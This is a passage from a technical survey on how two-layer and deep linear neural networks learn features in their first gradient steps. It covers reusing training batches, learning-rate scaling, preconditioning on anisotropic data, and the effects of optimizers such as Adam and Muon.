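and the sum starts at k = 0. The power of a applies entry by entry, and the error is about 1/√N in operator norm. The term k = 0 is the ordinary label-correlation vector of the new batch. The term k = 1 weights every sample by its projection on the first direction, which removes the cancellation between positive and negative u. For the target √2·u + 2uv, the part of β̂₂,₁ inside the target plane tends to a vector of length 2√2 along v.

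After multiplication by η₂, the k-th term has a norm of order N^(α₂ − k(½ − α₁)). It is therefore not negligible next to the initial weights if k is at most α₂/(½ − α₁), and this ratio, rounded down, is the number of possible new spikes. If α₁ + α₂ is below ½, there are none, and the two steps act like one. With α₁ = α₂ = 0.3, one new spike is possible. The order of the rates matters, since α₁ = 0.35 and α₂ = 0.4 allow two new spikes, while α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.35 allow three. A term is absent if its Hermite coefficient is zero. For tanh, c₂ = 0, so the k = 1 term is absent, which agrees with the failure of odd activations above.

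In a wide network, the number of spikes in the singular values of W can exceed the number of target directions the network has learned. For the target √2·u + u² + v², with its mean subtracted, the part of β̂₂,₁ inside the target plane also has length 2√2, but it points along u. W would have a new spike, although the network has learned no new target direction.

A wide network can also need one fewer step, as with z₁ + z₁z₂, which a network with order d neurons could fit after a single step. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* predicts that z₁ + z₁z₂ + H₃(z₂)z₃ takes three steps with a fixed number of neurons and two with order d neurons. In simulations at d = 256, with a function based on tanh in place of H₃, two steps gave a lower error than one. The exact result behind this reduction covers only one step, so the evidence for two steps is numerical.

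For some targets, the first step learns nothing that later steps can build on. Moniri and Hassani studied targets that are sums of functions of perpendicular projections. They proved that, with a fresh second batch, no β̂₂,ₖ overlaps in the limit with a direction whose function has no linear part. In their simulation with tanh neurons, the target H₃, d = 14,000, N = 20,000 and n = 40,000, no singular vector of W lined up with the target direction. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, also found that the overlap with the target direction stayed near zero for a single ReLU neuron with d = 5,000 and a new batch of 3d samples at every step.

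## Two steps on the same data: directions that fresh data cannot reveal

Dandi and colleagues also trained their ReLU neuron on the same 3d samples at every step. After two steps it clearly overlapped with the direction of the target H₃, whereas a neuron trained on new batches had learned nothing from twice as many samples. Repeating the batch adds no information about the target, so the gain comes from computing the second gradient on samples that have already changed the weights.

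### The label left in the weights

After the first step, the response of neuron j to an input x, ⟨wⱼ, x⟩, has shifted by about η₁c₁aⱼ⟨β̂, x⟩. If x is new, ⟨β̂, x⟩ consists of the target's linear part and Gaussian noise. If x is a training input xᵢ, there is one more term, because xᵢ is one of the n inputs that make up β̂:

⟨β̂, xᵢ⟩ ≈ (d/n)·yᵢ + c⋆₁⟨β⋆, xᵢ⟩ + Gᵢ.

The factor d/n is the squared length of xᵢ divided by n, and Gᵢ is Gaussian noise from the other samples, with variance (d/n)·E[y²].

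For the target H₃ with d = 1,000 and n = 4,000, sample i adds a vector of length 0.008|yᵢ| to β̂, which has length about 1.22. The added vector is small, but it points along xᵢ, which has length 32, so it adds 0.25yᵢ to ⟨β̂, xᵢ⟩. As a result, yᵢ accounts for 20 per cent of the variance of ⟨β̂, xᵢ⟩. On a new input x, ⟨β̂, x⟩ is uncorrelated with the label.

After the first step, the weights have no overlap with β⋆, but the neurons' responses to the training inputs already depend on the labels, and therefore on ⟨β⋆, xᵢ⟩. Dandi and colleagues call this hidden progress.

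### Powers of the labels

The second gradient averages yᵢxᵢ multiplied by the slope σ′ at the neuron's new response. Write that response as u + s·yᵢ, where s is the strength of the label's trace and u is the rest. A Taylor expansion gives

y·σ′(u + sy) = σ′(u)·y + σ″(u)·s·y² + ½σ‴(u)·s²·y³ + …

The first gradient contains only the average of inputs times their labels. The second also contains averages of inputs times squared and cubed labels, which can point towards β⋆ when β̂ does not.

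The label H₃(z) = z³ − 3z shows how. It is negative for z between 0 and √3 and positive above √3. In the average of z·y, many small negative products cancel a few large positive ones exactly, which is why H₃ has no linear part. Cubing the labels gives the large ones more weight, and the balance breaks:

E[z·H₃(z)³] = E[z¹⁰] − 9E[z⁸] + 27E[z⁶] − 27E[z⁴] = 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324.

Squaring the labels does not help here, because H₃² is an even function and its average product with z is zero.

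### What two steps can find

Dandi and colleagues worked out which target directions the first layer can learn when the number of neurons is fixed and n is proportional to d. Their Theorem 3.2 proves that if some polynomial F gives F(y)·⟨v, x⟩ a non-zero average for a target direction v, two steps on one batch with a suitable learning rate and weight decay give the first layer an overlap with v that does not shrink as d grows. With enough neurons, the layer spans all such directions. If no analytic F gives a non-zero average for any direction of the target, the layer learns nothing in any fixed number of steps.

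The theorem assumes an analytic activation with c₁ ≠ 0 and non-zero derivatives of every order at zero. By the second step, the weights depend on the samples, so Dandi and colleagues use dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics that describes all the responses through one random process.

| Target | Two steps, fresh batches | Two steps, one batch |
|---|---|---|
| H₃(z₁) | nothing | z₁ |
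| z₁ + H₃(z₂) | z₁ | z₁ and z₂ |
| H₄(z₁) | nothing | nothing |
| z₁ + z₂z₃ | z₁ | z₁ |
| z₁z₂z₃ | nothing | nothing |

Symmetry explains the last three rows. H₄ is even, so every function of the label is even and has no linear part. The target z₁ + z₂z₃ stays the same when z₂ and z₃ both change sign, so no function of its label correlates with either of them alone. The same holds for any two factors of z₁z₂z₃. Targets of the form g(z₁) + g(z₂) also remain half-learned, because every function of the label has the same exchange symmetry that limits learning from fresh batches.

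The ReLU neuron that found the direction of H₃ in two steps failed on H₄, as expected from the table. The theorem also refuted a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reusing data could lower the sample count for leap complexity L only to about dᴸᐟ². For H₃ that would mean about d^1.5 samples, but order d is enough.

### Using every sample twice

Some symmetric targets, such as H₄, need only a little more time. The square of H₄ has a quadratic part, so reusing data reduces learning H₄ to a problem with information exponent 2, which needs only slightly more than order d samples.

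Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Repetita Iuvant*, proved this for training with one sample at a time. Their algorithm takes a trial step on the sample, recomputes the gradient for the same sample at the trial point, and applies that gradient to the original weights. The trial step size is of order 1/d, but the sample's squared length is about d, so the neuron's response shifts by an amount of order 1. If some polynomial of the label has a linear part, about d steps give weak recovery. If none has a linear part but some polynomial has a quadratic part, about d·log² d steps are enough. Every polynomial link function falls into one of these two classes, and only the even ones are in the slower class.

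For d = 1,000, ignoring constants, learning H₃ takes about 1,000 samples instead of a million, and learning H₄ takes about 48,000 instead of a billion. In simulations with a ReLU activation, the network also learned all three directions of z₁z₂z₃ in about d·log d steps.

Reusing data does not help with every target. The label sign(z₁z₂z₃) takes only the values +1 and −1, so any function of it has the form A + By, and transforming it gives no new information. Arnaboldi and colleagues confirm that their algorithm does not learn this target in nearly linear time. If H₄(z₁) is added to the target, the network first finds z₁ through the squared label. Once z₁ is known, the rest of the target couples z₂ and z₃ quadratically, and in the simulation the network learned these directions after roughly another d·log d steps. The network learns the directions in sequence, as with a staircase function,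 but it needs a transformed label to do so.

Weak recovery does not by itself guarantee a small test error. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, independently proved that for single-index polynomials, about d samples, up to logarithmic factors, bring the test error to zero in the limit. Any method needs at least order d samples, since β⋆ has d unknown coordinates. Their Proposition 6 shows that some power of the label always has information exponent 1 or 2, and that the power needed is bounded by a constant that depends on the degree of the polynomial (and, for exponent 1, on the size of its odd part). For general link functions with generative exponent p⋆ above 2, the sample count is about d to the power p⋆ − 1.

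The algorithm of Lee and colleagues draws a new minibatch after every two gradient steps and scales each neuron back to length 1. The scaling causes an error that grows with the square of the step. The signal from the I-th power of the label shrinks like the I-th power of the learning rate, so lowering the learning rate can weaken the signal more than it reduces the error. They therefore keep the learning rate large and move each neuron only part of the way towards its new position. This multiplies the signal by the fraction moved and the error by the square of that fraction.

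They also give each neuron a random polynomial activation, because the signs of some coefficients have to match the unknown link function. A fixed share of the neurons satisfies this condition, though the share falls exponentially with the degree. In an experiment without these modifications, 1,024 ReLU neurons trained on a single batch for 16,384 steps learned H₃ with n close to d. Training on new batches of eight samples did not reach weak recovery even with on the order of d² samples.

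The two uses of a sample probably do not have to be consecutive. Arnaboldi and colleagues expect the same effect when a network passes through its training set repeatedly, because the other samples are nearly perpendicular to xᵢ and training on them should not erase the weights' component along xᵢ. Their theorems cover only immediate repetition.

### The first step has to be large enough

The y² term in the expansion above has a factor s and the y³ term a factor s², so both fade when the first step is small. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, calculated how the sample count depends on s. If the k-th power of the label has information exponent pₖ, learning through that power takes about

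s^(−2(k−1)) · d^max(pₖ − 1, 1)

samples, ignoring logarithms. The cheapest available power determines the total.

For H₃, the first three powers of the label have exponents 3, 2 and 1, so the routes need d², d/s² and d/s⁴ samples. Since s is at most of order 1, the squared label never needs more samples than the cubed one in this one-sample setting. With d = 1,000, training needs about 1,000 samples at a shift of s = 1 and about 100,000 at s = 0.1. Below s = 1/√d ≈ 0.03, reusing the data no longer helps, and training needs a million samples, as it would without reuse.

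Tsiolis and colleagues obtain a similar effect without taking two steps on W. They update the second-layer weight on a sample, then the first layer on the same sample. The new second-layer weight contains the label, so the first-layer gradient contains the label squared. In a simulation with one neuron, d = 50 and the target H₃, the number of samples needed stayed constant until the second-layer learning rate reached a threshold, then fell with the square of that rate.

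The effect of very small steps on a fixed dataset is less clear. Tsiolis and colleagues point out that the best known sample bounds for gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, still depend on the information exponent, although gradient flow uses all the data at every moment. But Dandi and colleagues expect gradient flow on the training loss to find the new directions. The two positions are compatible. The algorithm with the threshold discards each sample after two uses, so a small trace of its label has no time to build up, while gradient flow could accumulate it.

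### The wide network

When N is proportional to d, the first step shifts each neuron's response by only about η₁/√N, which tends to zero if η₁ = N^α₁ with α₁ below ½. Moniri and Hassani show that a large enough second step can still use the labels' powers, because these small shifts line up across all the neurons.

The expansion of the second gradient from the previous section (their Theorem 3) holds for reused batches too. It rests on the identity

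Hₖ(u + v) = Σⱼ (k choose j) · vʲ · Hₖ₋ⱼ(u),

where u is the neuron's initial response and v is the shift. The term vᵏ gives the k-th rank-one matrix. The mixed terms keep a factor Hₖ₋ⱼ(u), whose entries are nearly uncorrelated, and their operator norm is too small to matter. Two steps on the same batch therefore give

W₂ ≈ W₀ + c₁(η₁ + η₂)·aβ̂ᵀ + Σₖ (k + 1)cₖ₊₁(c₁η₁)ᵏη₂ · aᵏ⁺¹β̂₂,ₖᵀ

Here β̂₂,ₖ is again the average of y·pᵏ·x with p = ⟨β̂, x⟩, now over the same batch that produced β̂.

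As with fresh batches, the number of terms in the sum is α₂/(½ − α₁) rounded down (Theorem 4), or the degree of σ′ if that is smaller.

The k-th term has size η₂(η₁/√N)ᵏ, so a first new spike requires η₁η₂ to be at least of order √N, which is 100 for N = 10,000. Two steps at rate 5 give a product of 25 and act roughly like one step at rate 10. Raising both rates to 20 gives a product of 400, which should add a direction. In the limit, two steps on the same batch with α₁ + α₂ below ½ equal a single step at rate η₁ + η₂ (Corollary 5). If the first rate is constant, the second must be at least of order √N to add a direction.

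### Fresh and reused batches compared

The count of spikes does not reveal what they point to. For targets that are sums of functions of perpendicular projections, Moniri and Hassani computed the inner product of β̂₂,q with the direction of any one of those functions. Let z be the input's projection on that direction and ℓ the linear part of the whole target. On a reused batch (Theorem 6), the inner product tends to

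E[z · y · ((d/n)·y + ℓ + G)^q],

where G is independent Gaussian noise with variance (d/n)·E[y²]. On a fresh batch (Theorem 8), the term (d/n)·y is missing:

E[z · y · (ℓ + G)^q].

In the fresh case G has variance (d/n₁)·E[y²], where n₁ is the size of the first batch. (The printed theorem has the second batch's size there, but the noise comes from β̂, which uses only the first batch. The conclusion does not depend on it.)

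If the function along z has no linear part, then ℓ does not contain z. The fresh-batch average splits into one term with the factor E[z · y], where y includes only that function, and other terms with the factor E[z]. Both factors are zero, so the alignment is zero for every q. This argument requires the target to be a sum of separate functions, so it does not cover staircases such as √2·u + 2uv.

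On a reused batch with the target H₃, ℓ is zero and the calculation for q = 2 is short:

E[z · H₃ · ((d/n)·H₃ + G)²] = (d/n)²·E[z·H₃³] + E[G²]·E[z·H₃] = 324(d/n)².

The cross term drops out because G has mean zero, and E[z·H₃] is zero. For q = 1 the result is (d/n)·E[z·H₃²] = 0, so the target direction first appears at k = 2 and requires η₂η₁² to be at least of order N. The requirement is weaker for other targets, such as H₂ + H₃, where the squared label has a linear part and q = 1 gives 12(d/n).

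The alignment comes from the effect of a single label on the weights, so it weakens as the batch grows. The inner product for H₃ is 324 at n = d, about 20 at n = 4d and 3.2 at n = 10d. Measured values, averaged over 100 trials with n = 6,000 and d between 600 and 12,000, followed the formula closely.

### The simulation

Moniri and Hassani also ran their simulation with tanh neurons and the target H₃ on reused data, with the same n = 40,000, d = 14,000 and N = 20,000. The exponents α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.4 give learning rates of about 19.5 and 52.5. Two new spikes are possible by the general count, but the k = 1 term is absent for tanh, which leaves the spike along β̂ and the one with k = 2.

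On reused data, W had one singular value outside the bulk after the first step and two after the second. The top singular vector was β̂, which is pure noise for this target, and the second aligned with β⋆. No singular vector aligned with β⋆ on fresh data.

The theory predicts an inner product of 324 · 0.35² ≈ 40 between β̂₂,₂ and β⋆. A few samples with extreme labels dominate β̂₂,₂ and make it very long. By a rough estimate, its length is about 250, which gives a cosine of about 0.16 with β⋆. A random vector in 14,000 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.008. The k = 2 term is exactly at its threshold here, since α₂ − 2(½ − α₁) = 0, so its size does not change as the network grows, and constants determine whether it leaves the bulk.

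### The slope and its average

The formula for W₂ probably gives the wrong coefficients on reused data. It includes only the label's effect through β̂, which is proportional to the average slope c₁. But the remainder B from the first step also contains each training input, so the full shift that sample i causes in its own response is η₁aⱼ(d/n)yᵢ·σ′(⟨wⱼ, xᵢ⟩), with the neuron's actual slope in place of c₁. Although B is negligible in operator norm, its contribution to this shift is as large as the contribution through β̂, entry by entry. Tsiolis and colleagues keep the actual slope in their narrow-network formula, so the coefficient of the label's k-th power is built from σ⁽ᵏ⁾·(σ′)ᵏ⁻¹, where σ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th derivative of σ.

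For tanh, the correction strengthens the effect. The cubed label's coefficient is proportional to E[σ‴σ′²] ≈ −0.49, compared with E[σ‴]·c₁² ≈ −0.13 in the formula that uses the average slope. Without the correction, a ReLU network could not learn H₃, because ReLU has no odd Hermite coefficients above the first. In the simulations of Arnaboldi and colleagues, ReLU neurons learned H₃ in about d steps. The correction does not change the powers of N, so the rule for when a new spike can appear stays the same as long as the corrected coefficient is not zero.

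### The loss and the open cases

Moniri and Hassani train on the correlation loss and treat the squared error as effectively equivalent when the initialization is this small. After the first step, the output is of order η₁/√N, which tends to zero for α₁ below ½, so the residuals stay close to the labels. At the largest useful learning rate, the output is of order 1 and the two losses are no longer equivalent.

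They leave open the case where both steps use that rate, in which the remainder ηB is no longer negligible. Treating ηB as independent noise is reasonable for new inputs, but on a reused batch it contains part of every training label, so a theory of this case would have to keep track of it. Their theorems also cover only the weights, and no formula yet exists for the test error of a wide network after two steps on the same data.

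## Uneven input data and preconditioned optimizers

So far, the inputs have varied equally in all directions, but real inputs vary more in some directions than in others. In photographs, for example, neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together, so most of the variation is along a few directions in pixel space. On such data, the first step still changes each neuron's weights by a multiple of β̂, but β̂ generally no longer points towards β⋆, however large the batch is.

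### Why the step learns Σβ⋆

Let the inputs be Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, so that their variance along a unit vector v is vᵀΣv. The earlier sections are the case where Σ is the identity. Write x = Σ¹ᐟ²z with a standard Gaussian z. For the target g(⟨x, β⋆⟩), integration by parts in z gives

E[yx] = E[g′(⟨x, β⋆⟩)] · Σβ⋆,

which is a form of Stein's identity. The first factor is a number, so with enough data β̂ points along Σβ⋆. The two directions agree only if β⋆ is an eigenvector of Σ.

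Four inputs are enough to show the size of the error. Take (4, 1), (4, −1), (−4, 1) and (−4, −1), whose variance is 16 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and let the label be x₁ + 4x₂. The labels are 8, 0, 0 and −8, and

β̂ = ¼ · [8·(4, 1) − 8·(−4, −1)] = (16, 4).

The learned direction, (4, 1), is 62 degrees from the target direction, (1, 4). Both coordinates contribute equally to the label's variance, but the neurons turn almost entirely towards the first coordinate. If the inputs are Gaussian with the same covariance, the best function of the learned projection 4x₁ + x₂ explains only 56 per cent of the label's variance.

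Zhang, Moniri and colleagues (2025), in *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning*, computed the error in high dimensions. They proved that, in the proportional limit and at a constant learning rate, the first step still adds c₁ηaβ̂ᵀ to W₀, up to an error that vanishes in operator norm. They draw β⋆ at random and independently of Σ, so the shape of the data gives no hint about the target. Let m₁ be the average eigenvalue of Σ and m₂ the average squared eigenvalue. The cosine between β̂ and β⋆ then tends to

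c⋆₁m₁ / √(c⋆₁²m₂ + (d/n) · E[y²] · m₁),

where c⋆₁ is now the average slope of g when its argument has variance m₁. For the identity this is the formula from the earlier sections. With unlimited data it becomes m₁/√m₂, which equals 1 only if all the eigenvalues are equal. If a tenth of the directions have variance 100 and the rest have variance 1, the cosine cannot exceed 0.34.

### When the data vary most along the target

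The bias vanishes when β⋆ is an eigenvector of Σ, and if its eigenvalue is large, the uneven data make the target easier to learn. *Learning in the Presence of Low-dimensional Structure* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2023) studies the most favourable case, where the inputs have variance 1 + Λ along one direction µ and variance 1 in every direction orthogonal to it. The target is a polynomial of degree p in the projection onto µ, with information exponent k, and n is proportional to d.

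The training procedure takes one gradient step on a ReLU network with random biases, rescales each neuron so that its mean squared response over the batch is 1, and refits the second layer on new data. If Λ is much larger than d^(1−1/k), raising n/d can make the test error arbitrarily small.

The threshold is the point where the signal in the gradient exceeds the sampling noise. A random neuron has an overlap of about 1/√d with µ. Inputs are longer along µ by a factor of about √Λ, so the correlation between the neuron's response and the target's argument is about √(Λ/d). The gradient along µ gains another factor of √Λ, so the degree-k term has size √Λ · (Λ/d)^((k−1)/2). With a batch of order d, the sampling noise is of order 1, so the signal exceeds it when Λᵏ is larger than dᵏ⁻¹. For the target H₃ and d = 1,000, Λ must be well above 100. With even data, a single step needs about d³ samples.

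A larger Λ also helps kernel methods. Ba and colleagues show that if Λ grows as a power of d between 1 − 1/ℓ and 1 − 1/(ℓ + 1), kernel ridge regression learns only the parts of the target up to degree ℓ. To learn the whole target it needs Λ of at least d^(1−1/p), while the network's requirement depends on k, which is never larger than p. For H₂ + H₃ and d = 1,000, the required scales are 100 for the kernel and 32 for the network.

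The setting is favorable because principal component analysis, which finds the directions of largest variance, could recover µ without labels. The 2023 paper acknowledges this and studies how standard methods behave without such preprocessing.

If µ and β⋆ differ, the bias returns, and the learned direction is β⋆ + Λ⟨µ, β⋆⟩µ. With Λ = 100 and an overlap of 0.2, it is β⋆ + 20µ, whose cosine is 0.999 with µ and only 0.25 with β⋆. Wu, a co-author of the paper, concludes in the talk *Feature learning in two-layer neural networks under structured data* that one step does not find the target in this case but gives later steps a warm start. In the example, a cosine of 0.25 is much better than the 0.03 of a random neuron in 1,000 dimensions.

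### A second direction in the gradient

Strongly uneven data can also raise the rank of the first step. The remainder B, which is negligible in operator norm for even data, grows along µ when the inputs have large components in that direction. The bounds of Sonthalia and colleagues allow B to be about Λ/√n times as large as the rank-one part, so it can matter once Λ exceeds √n.

The extra term is again a rank-one matrix, and its input direction is µ. But each neuron receives its own multiple of µ, which depends on how its slope varies with the input's coordinate along µ. These multiples are not proportional to the second-layer weights, so the term does not merge with c₁aβ̂ᵀ. For smooth activations, the theory distinguishes these ranges:

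| Extra variance Λ | First gradient |
|---|---|
| below √n | about rank one, along β̂ |
| between √n and n | about rank two, along β̂ and µ |
| n or more | about rank one, along µ |

The results also require fewer samples than dimensions and some correlation between the residuals and µ. In the second range, the neurons' slopes must also vary enough along µ. In the accompanying experiments with n = 750, d = 1,000 and N = 1,250, the gradient had one singular value outside the bulk at Λ ≈ 5 and two at Λ ≈ 140, which agrees with the predicted change from one to two at Λ ≈ √n ≈ 27.

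ReLU shifts the balance towards µ. At Λ ≈ 5, with the other variances decaying from one direction to the next, the part of the gradient from the residuals was much weaker with ReLU than with ELU, Swish or Softplus, smooth activations of similar shape. Regularization can also shift the balance. Adding noise to the inputs strengthens the part from the residuals, while penalizing the output's sensitivity to the input strengthens the part along µ.

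### Data in clusters

If the inputs come from a mixture of zero-mean Gaussians, each with its own covariance Σ_c, Stein's identity holds within each cluster c, and β̂ tends to a weighted average of the vectors Σ_cβ⋆. A cluster with a non-zero mean would also add that mean times the cluster's average label.

*Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* assumes data with zero means and covariances equal to the identity plus a few stretched directions. Its main result is that the learning rate η and the largest variance of the data matter mainly through their product. In the scaling used here, if this product grows more slowly than d^(1/2−1/l), the activation after the step can be replaced by a polynomial of degree l − 1 plus noise without changing the training and test errors in the limit. A constant product therefore gives a linear model, as it did for even data.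 A larger product raises the polynomial's degree, so the network can learn more of the target.

The spread of the data and the learning rate are not fully interchangeable. In simulations with d = n = 1,000, two clusters and a ReLU target, the test error for a given product of the two was lower when the spread was larger and the learning rate smaller. The error also fell as the stretched directions of the two clusters moved closer together. On two binary tasks with images from a generator trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing photographs, the polynomial model nearly matched the network's error. This is only modest evidence about real images, because preprocessing had centred and rescaled the images and added noise so that they met most of the assumptions.

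### Undoing the bias

If the step learns Σβ⋆, multiplying by the inverse of Σ should restore β⋆. Zhang and colleagues replace the gradient matrix G by

G · (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹, where Σ̂ = XᵀX/n

is the covariance of the batch and λ ≥ 0 is a small regularization parameter. In the four-input example with λ = 0, the inverse divides the first coordinate of (16, 4) by 16 and the second by 1, which gives (1, 4), the target direction.

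Multiplying a gradient by a matrix before taking the step is called preconditioning. This choice matches one half of KFAC, a 2015 optimizer that approximates the curvature of the loss in each layer with two smaller matrices, one for the input side and one for the output side. For a d by d layer, the full curvature matrix has d⁴ entries, while the two smaller matrices together have 2d².

The corrected step still has rank one to leading order, because (aβ̂ᵀ)M = a(Mβ̂)ᵀ for any symmetric matrix M. Every neuron moves along the same vector, (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹β̂, which is the ridge regression estimate of the target's linear part. Zhang and colleagues prove that its cosine with β⋆ tends to 1 when n/d goes to infinity and λ goes to zero. They assume Gaussian inputs, a Lipschitz activation, a random β⋆ and a target with a linear part. The last assumption excludes targets such as H₃, which have no linear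 part for the regression to estimate.

They tested the formulas with d = 200, n = 6,000, N = 1,000, label noise of variance 1 and the target H₁ + H₂/√2. Half of the directions had variance 1 + ε and the other half 1 − ε. The formulas give these cosines with β⋆ for λ close to zero:

| ε | Plain gradient step | Corrected step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

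In the simulations, averaged over 30 trials, the plain step likewise got worse as ε grew, while the corrected step stayed accurate. The corrected step did lose some accuracy at ε = 0.9, because the inverse magnifies sampling noise in directions with little variance. Its advantage also shrank with fewer samples. At d = 900, n = 5,000 and ε = 0.5, without regularization, the cosines were about 0.75 for the plain step and 0.79 for the corrected one.

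Rescaling the inputs to have equal variance in all directions would also remove the bias, but the network would then learn the target direction in the rescaled coordinates, Σ¹ᐟ²β⋆, which is wrong if the network later moves to a task with a different Σ. Zhang and colleagues showed this on a simpler problem, a linear two-layer network trained for many steps with 100 inputs, 15 outputs and a hidden layer of 8. With batch normalization, which rescales the neurons' inputs during training, gradient descent reached a low training loss but did not find the right 8-dimensional subspace. KFAC found the subspace and had the lowest error on a new task. Adam and natural gradient descent, whose curvature matrix KFAC approximates, did worse on both measures.

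### Longer training on stretched data

For targets without a linear part, a corrected first step is not enough, so it matters how uneven data affect the rest of training. *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies a single ReLU neuron trained by gradient flow on data stretched along one direction µ. Perfect alignment of µ with β⋆ can hurt, because if the information exponent s is above 2 and Λ lies between a constant and d^((s−2)/(s−1)), a neuron kept at length 1 then never reaches an overlap with β⋆ above order 1/√d, even with unlimited data. For s = 4 and d = 1,000, the upper limit on Λ is about 100.

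This failure comes from the squared error, which includes the average square of the neuron's own output. On stretched data, this average grows as the neuron turns towards µ, and its gradient pushes the neuron away from the target direction. On even data, the average is the same for every direction, so there is no such push. The one-step result of Ba and colleagues avoids the problem because their network's output starts close to zero and barely affects the gradient.

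Dividing the neuron's response by its standard deviation over the data, much as batch normalization does, removes the force. The neuron then finds the target, and preconditioning with the inverse covariance lowers the number of samples that the guarantee requires. For s = 4 and a fixed accuracy, ignoring logarithms, the guarantees are:

| Extra variance Λ | Overlap of µ and β⋆ | Samples, normalized | Samples, normalized and preconditioned |
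|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | d⁴ | d⁴ |
| d^0.4 | random, about d^−0.5 | d^4.8 | d⁴ |
| d^0.4 | d^−0.25 | d^3.9 | d^3.1 |
| d^0.4 | 1 | d^3.6 | d^2.8 |
| d^0.9 | 1 | d^3.1 | d^1.3 |

When the inputs are moderately stretched in a random direction, the guarantee is worse than for even data unless the gradient is preconditioned. These counts are sufficient, not necessary, so the second row does not prove that such data are harder to learn from. For ReLU, the guarantees also need a much larger set of unlabelled inputs, of order n², to estimate the covariance.

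### Adam and Muon

KFAC's input-side correction changes the direction of the step but not its rank. Adam and Muon change the gradient in other ways, and their effect on the step's nearly low-rank structure is less well understood.

Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's size. On the first step the estimate is the entry's own absolute value, so the update is essentially the matrix of signs. The signs of the rank-one matrix aβ̂ᵀ also form a rank-one matrix, but its rows are multiples of the vector of signs of β̂ instead of β̂ itself. If the target depends on a single coordinate out of 1,000, β̂ has one large entry and 999 small noisy ones, and taking signs gives them all equal weight. The cosine between the sign vector and β⋆ is then 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.03. This calculation leaves out the remainder B, whose entries are often as large as those of the rank-one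 part and can flip many signs.

Muon, introduced in 2024, takes the gradient's singular value decomposition UDVᵀ and uses UVᵀ as the update, so all the singular values become equal. In the ReLU example with d = 1,000 and n = N = 2,000, the rank-one part makes up 71 per cent of the sum of the squared entries of G. In Muon's update it is one of 1,000 equal terms and makes up 0.1 per cent, so the change in the weights is no longer nearly low-rank.

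The direction β̂ is still present, paired with a left singular vector close to a. Summing the rows of UVᵀ with weights a nearly cancels the other 999 directions, so the sum points along β̂. To first order, the network's output therefore still changes along β̂, although very little of any single neuron's movement is in that direction. Muon does not remove the Σβ⋆ bias either, since it does not change the gradient's singular vectors.

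Published analyses of Muon address longer training in simpler models. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) studies a model of grokking, in which a network begins to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. It proves that Muon shifts the updates towards directions that few neurons have learned, which makes the neurons more likely to learn different features.

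Equal singular values also change the order in which the network learns features. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) shows this for a product of two weight matrices trained on whitened data. In this setting, gradient descent learns strong features before weak ones because of the gradient's size, which full-batch training with a Muon-like rule discards. Noise from small batches restores this order on average, because a strong feature keeps its sign under noise more often than a weak one.

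The order of learning can affect which features the network uses. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) trained networks on images that contained both a handwritten digit, which determined the correct label, and a pixel feature. The network trained with gradient descent relied mainly on the digit, while the one trained with Muon relied mainly on the pixel feature.

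## Deeper networks and networks trained in practice

The theorems so far cover the first layer of a network with one hidden layer, usually with the second layer fixed. Networks in practice have many layers, all trained together for thousands of steps. Depth is the easier part to add, because in two simplified deep networks the first gradient step changes a layer by a matrix of rank exactly one.

### Every layer of a deep linear network

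A deep linear network has no activation functions, so its output is the input multiplied by one weight matrix after another. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated the effect of one gradient step on all the layers of such a network under the mean-field scaling.

Write hₗ(x) for the vector that layer l computes from the input x, with h₀(x) = x, and gₗ for the direction in which that vector has to move to raise the output fastest. With activation functions, gₗ would depend on the input, because the slopes do. In a linear network it is the same for every input. The change to the matrix between layers l and l + 1 is therefore proportional to

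gₗ₊₁ · [(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ hₗ(xᵢ)]ᵀ

if the labels again replace the residuals. This has rank one exactly, with no remainder B, because there are no slopes to vary. The vector in brackets is β̂ after it has passed through the earlier layers.

The changes add up with depth. In layer 1, the step moves h₁(x) by s·g₁, where s is proportional to η⟨β̂, x⟩. The next matrix turns g₁ into g₂ + u, where u is perpendicular to g₂ and has the same length, and the update to that matrix adds another s·g₂. Layer 2 therefore changes by s·(2g₂ + u), and the squared length of this change is 2² + 1² = 5 times that in layer 1. The factor is 3² + 2² + 1² = 14 in layer 3 and 385 in layer 10.

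Bhandarkar and Hanin state the result for the matrix of inner products between the training inputs' representations in layer l. As the width goes to infinity, one gradient step adds a single rank-one term to this matrix, with a strength proportional to 1² + … + l². They checked this in ten-layer networks with d = 30, n = 10 and widths from 100 to 5,000. At large widths, both the shape of the update and the depth factor matched the theory.

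A deep layer therefore needs a smaller learning rate than the first one. For a network as wide as its input, the step affects a regression on layer l once η² · (1² + … + l²) is of order 1, by a rough conversion to the scale used here. The first layer needs a constant η, as Ba and colleagues found, while layer 14 needs a rate about 32 times smaller.

The benefit for prediction is modest. Ridge regression on the trained features gives the prediction from the untrained features, multiplied by a constant of at least 1, so the step reverses some of the shrinkage that the ridge penalty causes. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, ridge regression on the trained features never beats ridge regression on the untrained features with the best penalty.

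Ba and colleagues did find a gain for such inputs. Bhandarkar and Hanin attribute the difference to the nonlinear activation, but the comparisons also differ. Ba and colleagues use the same penalty before and after the step, while Bhandarkar and Hanin use the best penalty for the untrained features. In a linear network with even data, the step can help only by correcting an excessive penalty.

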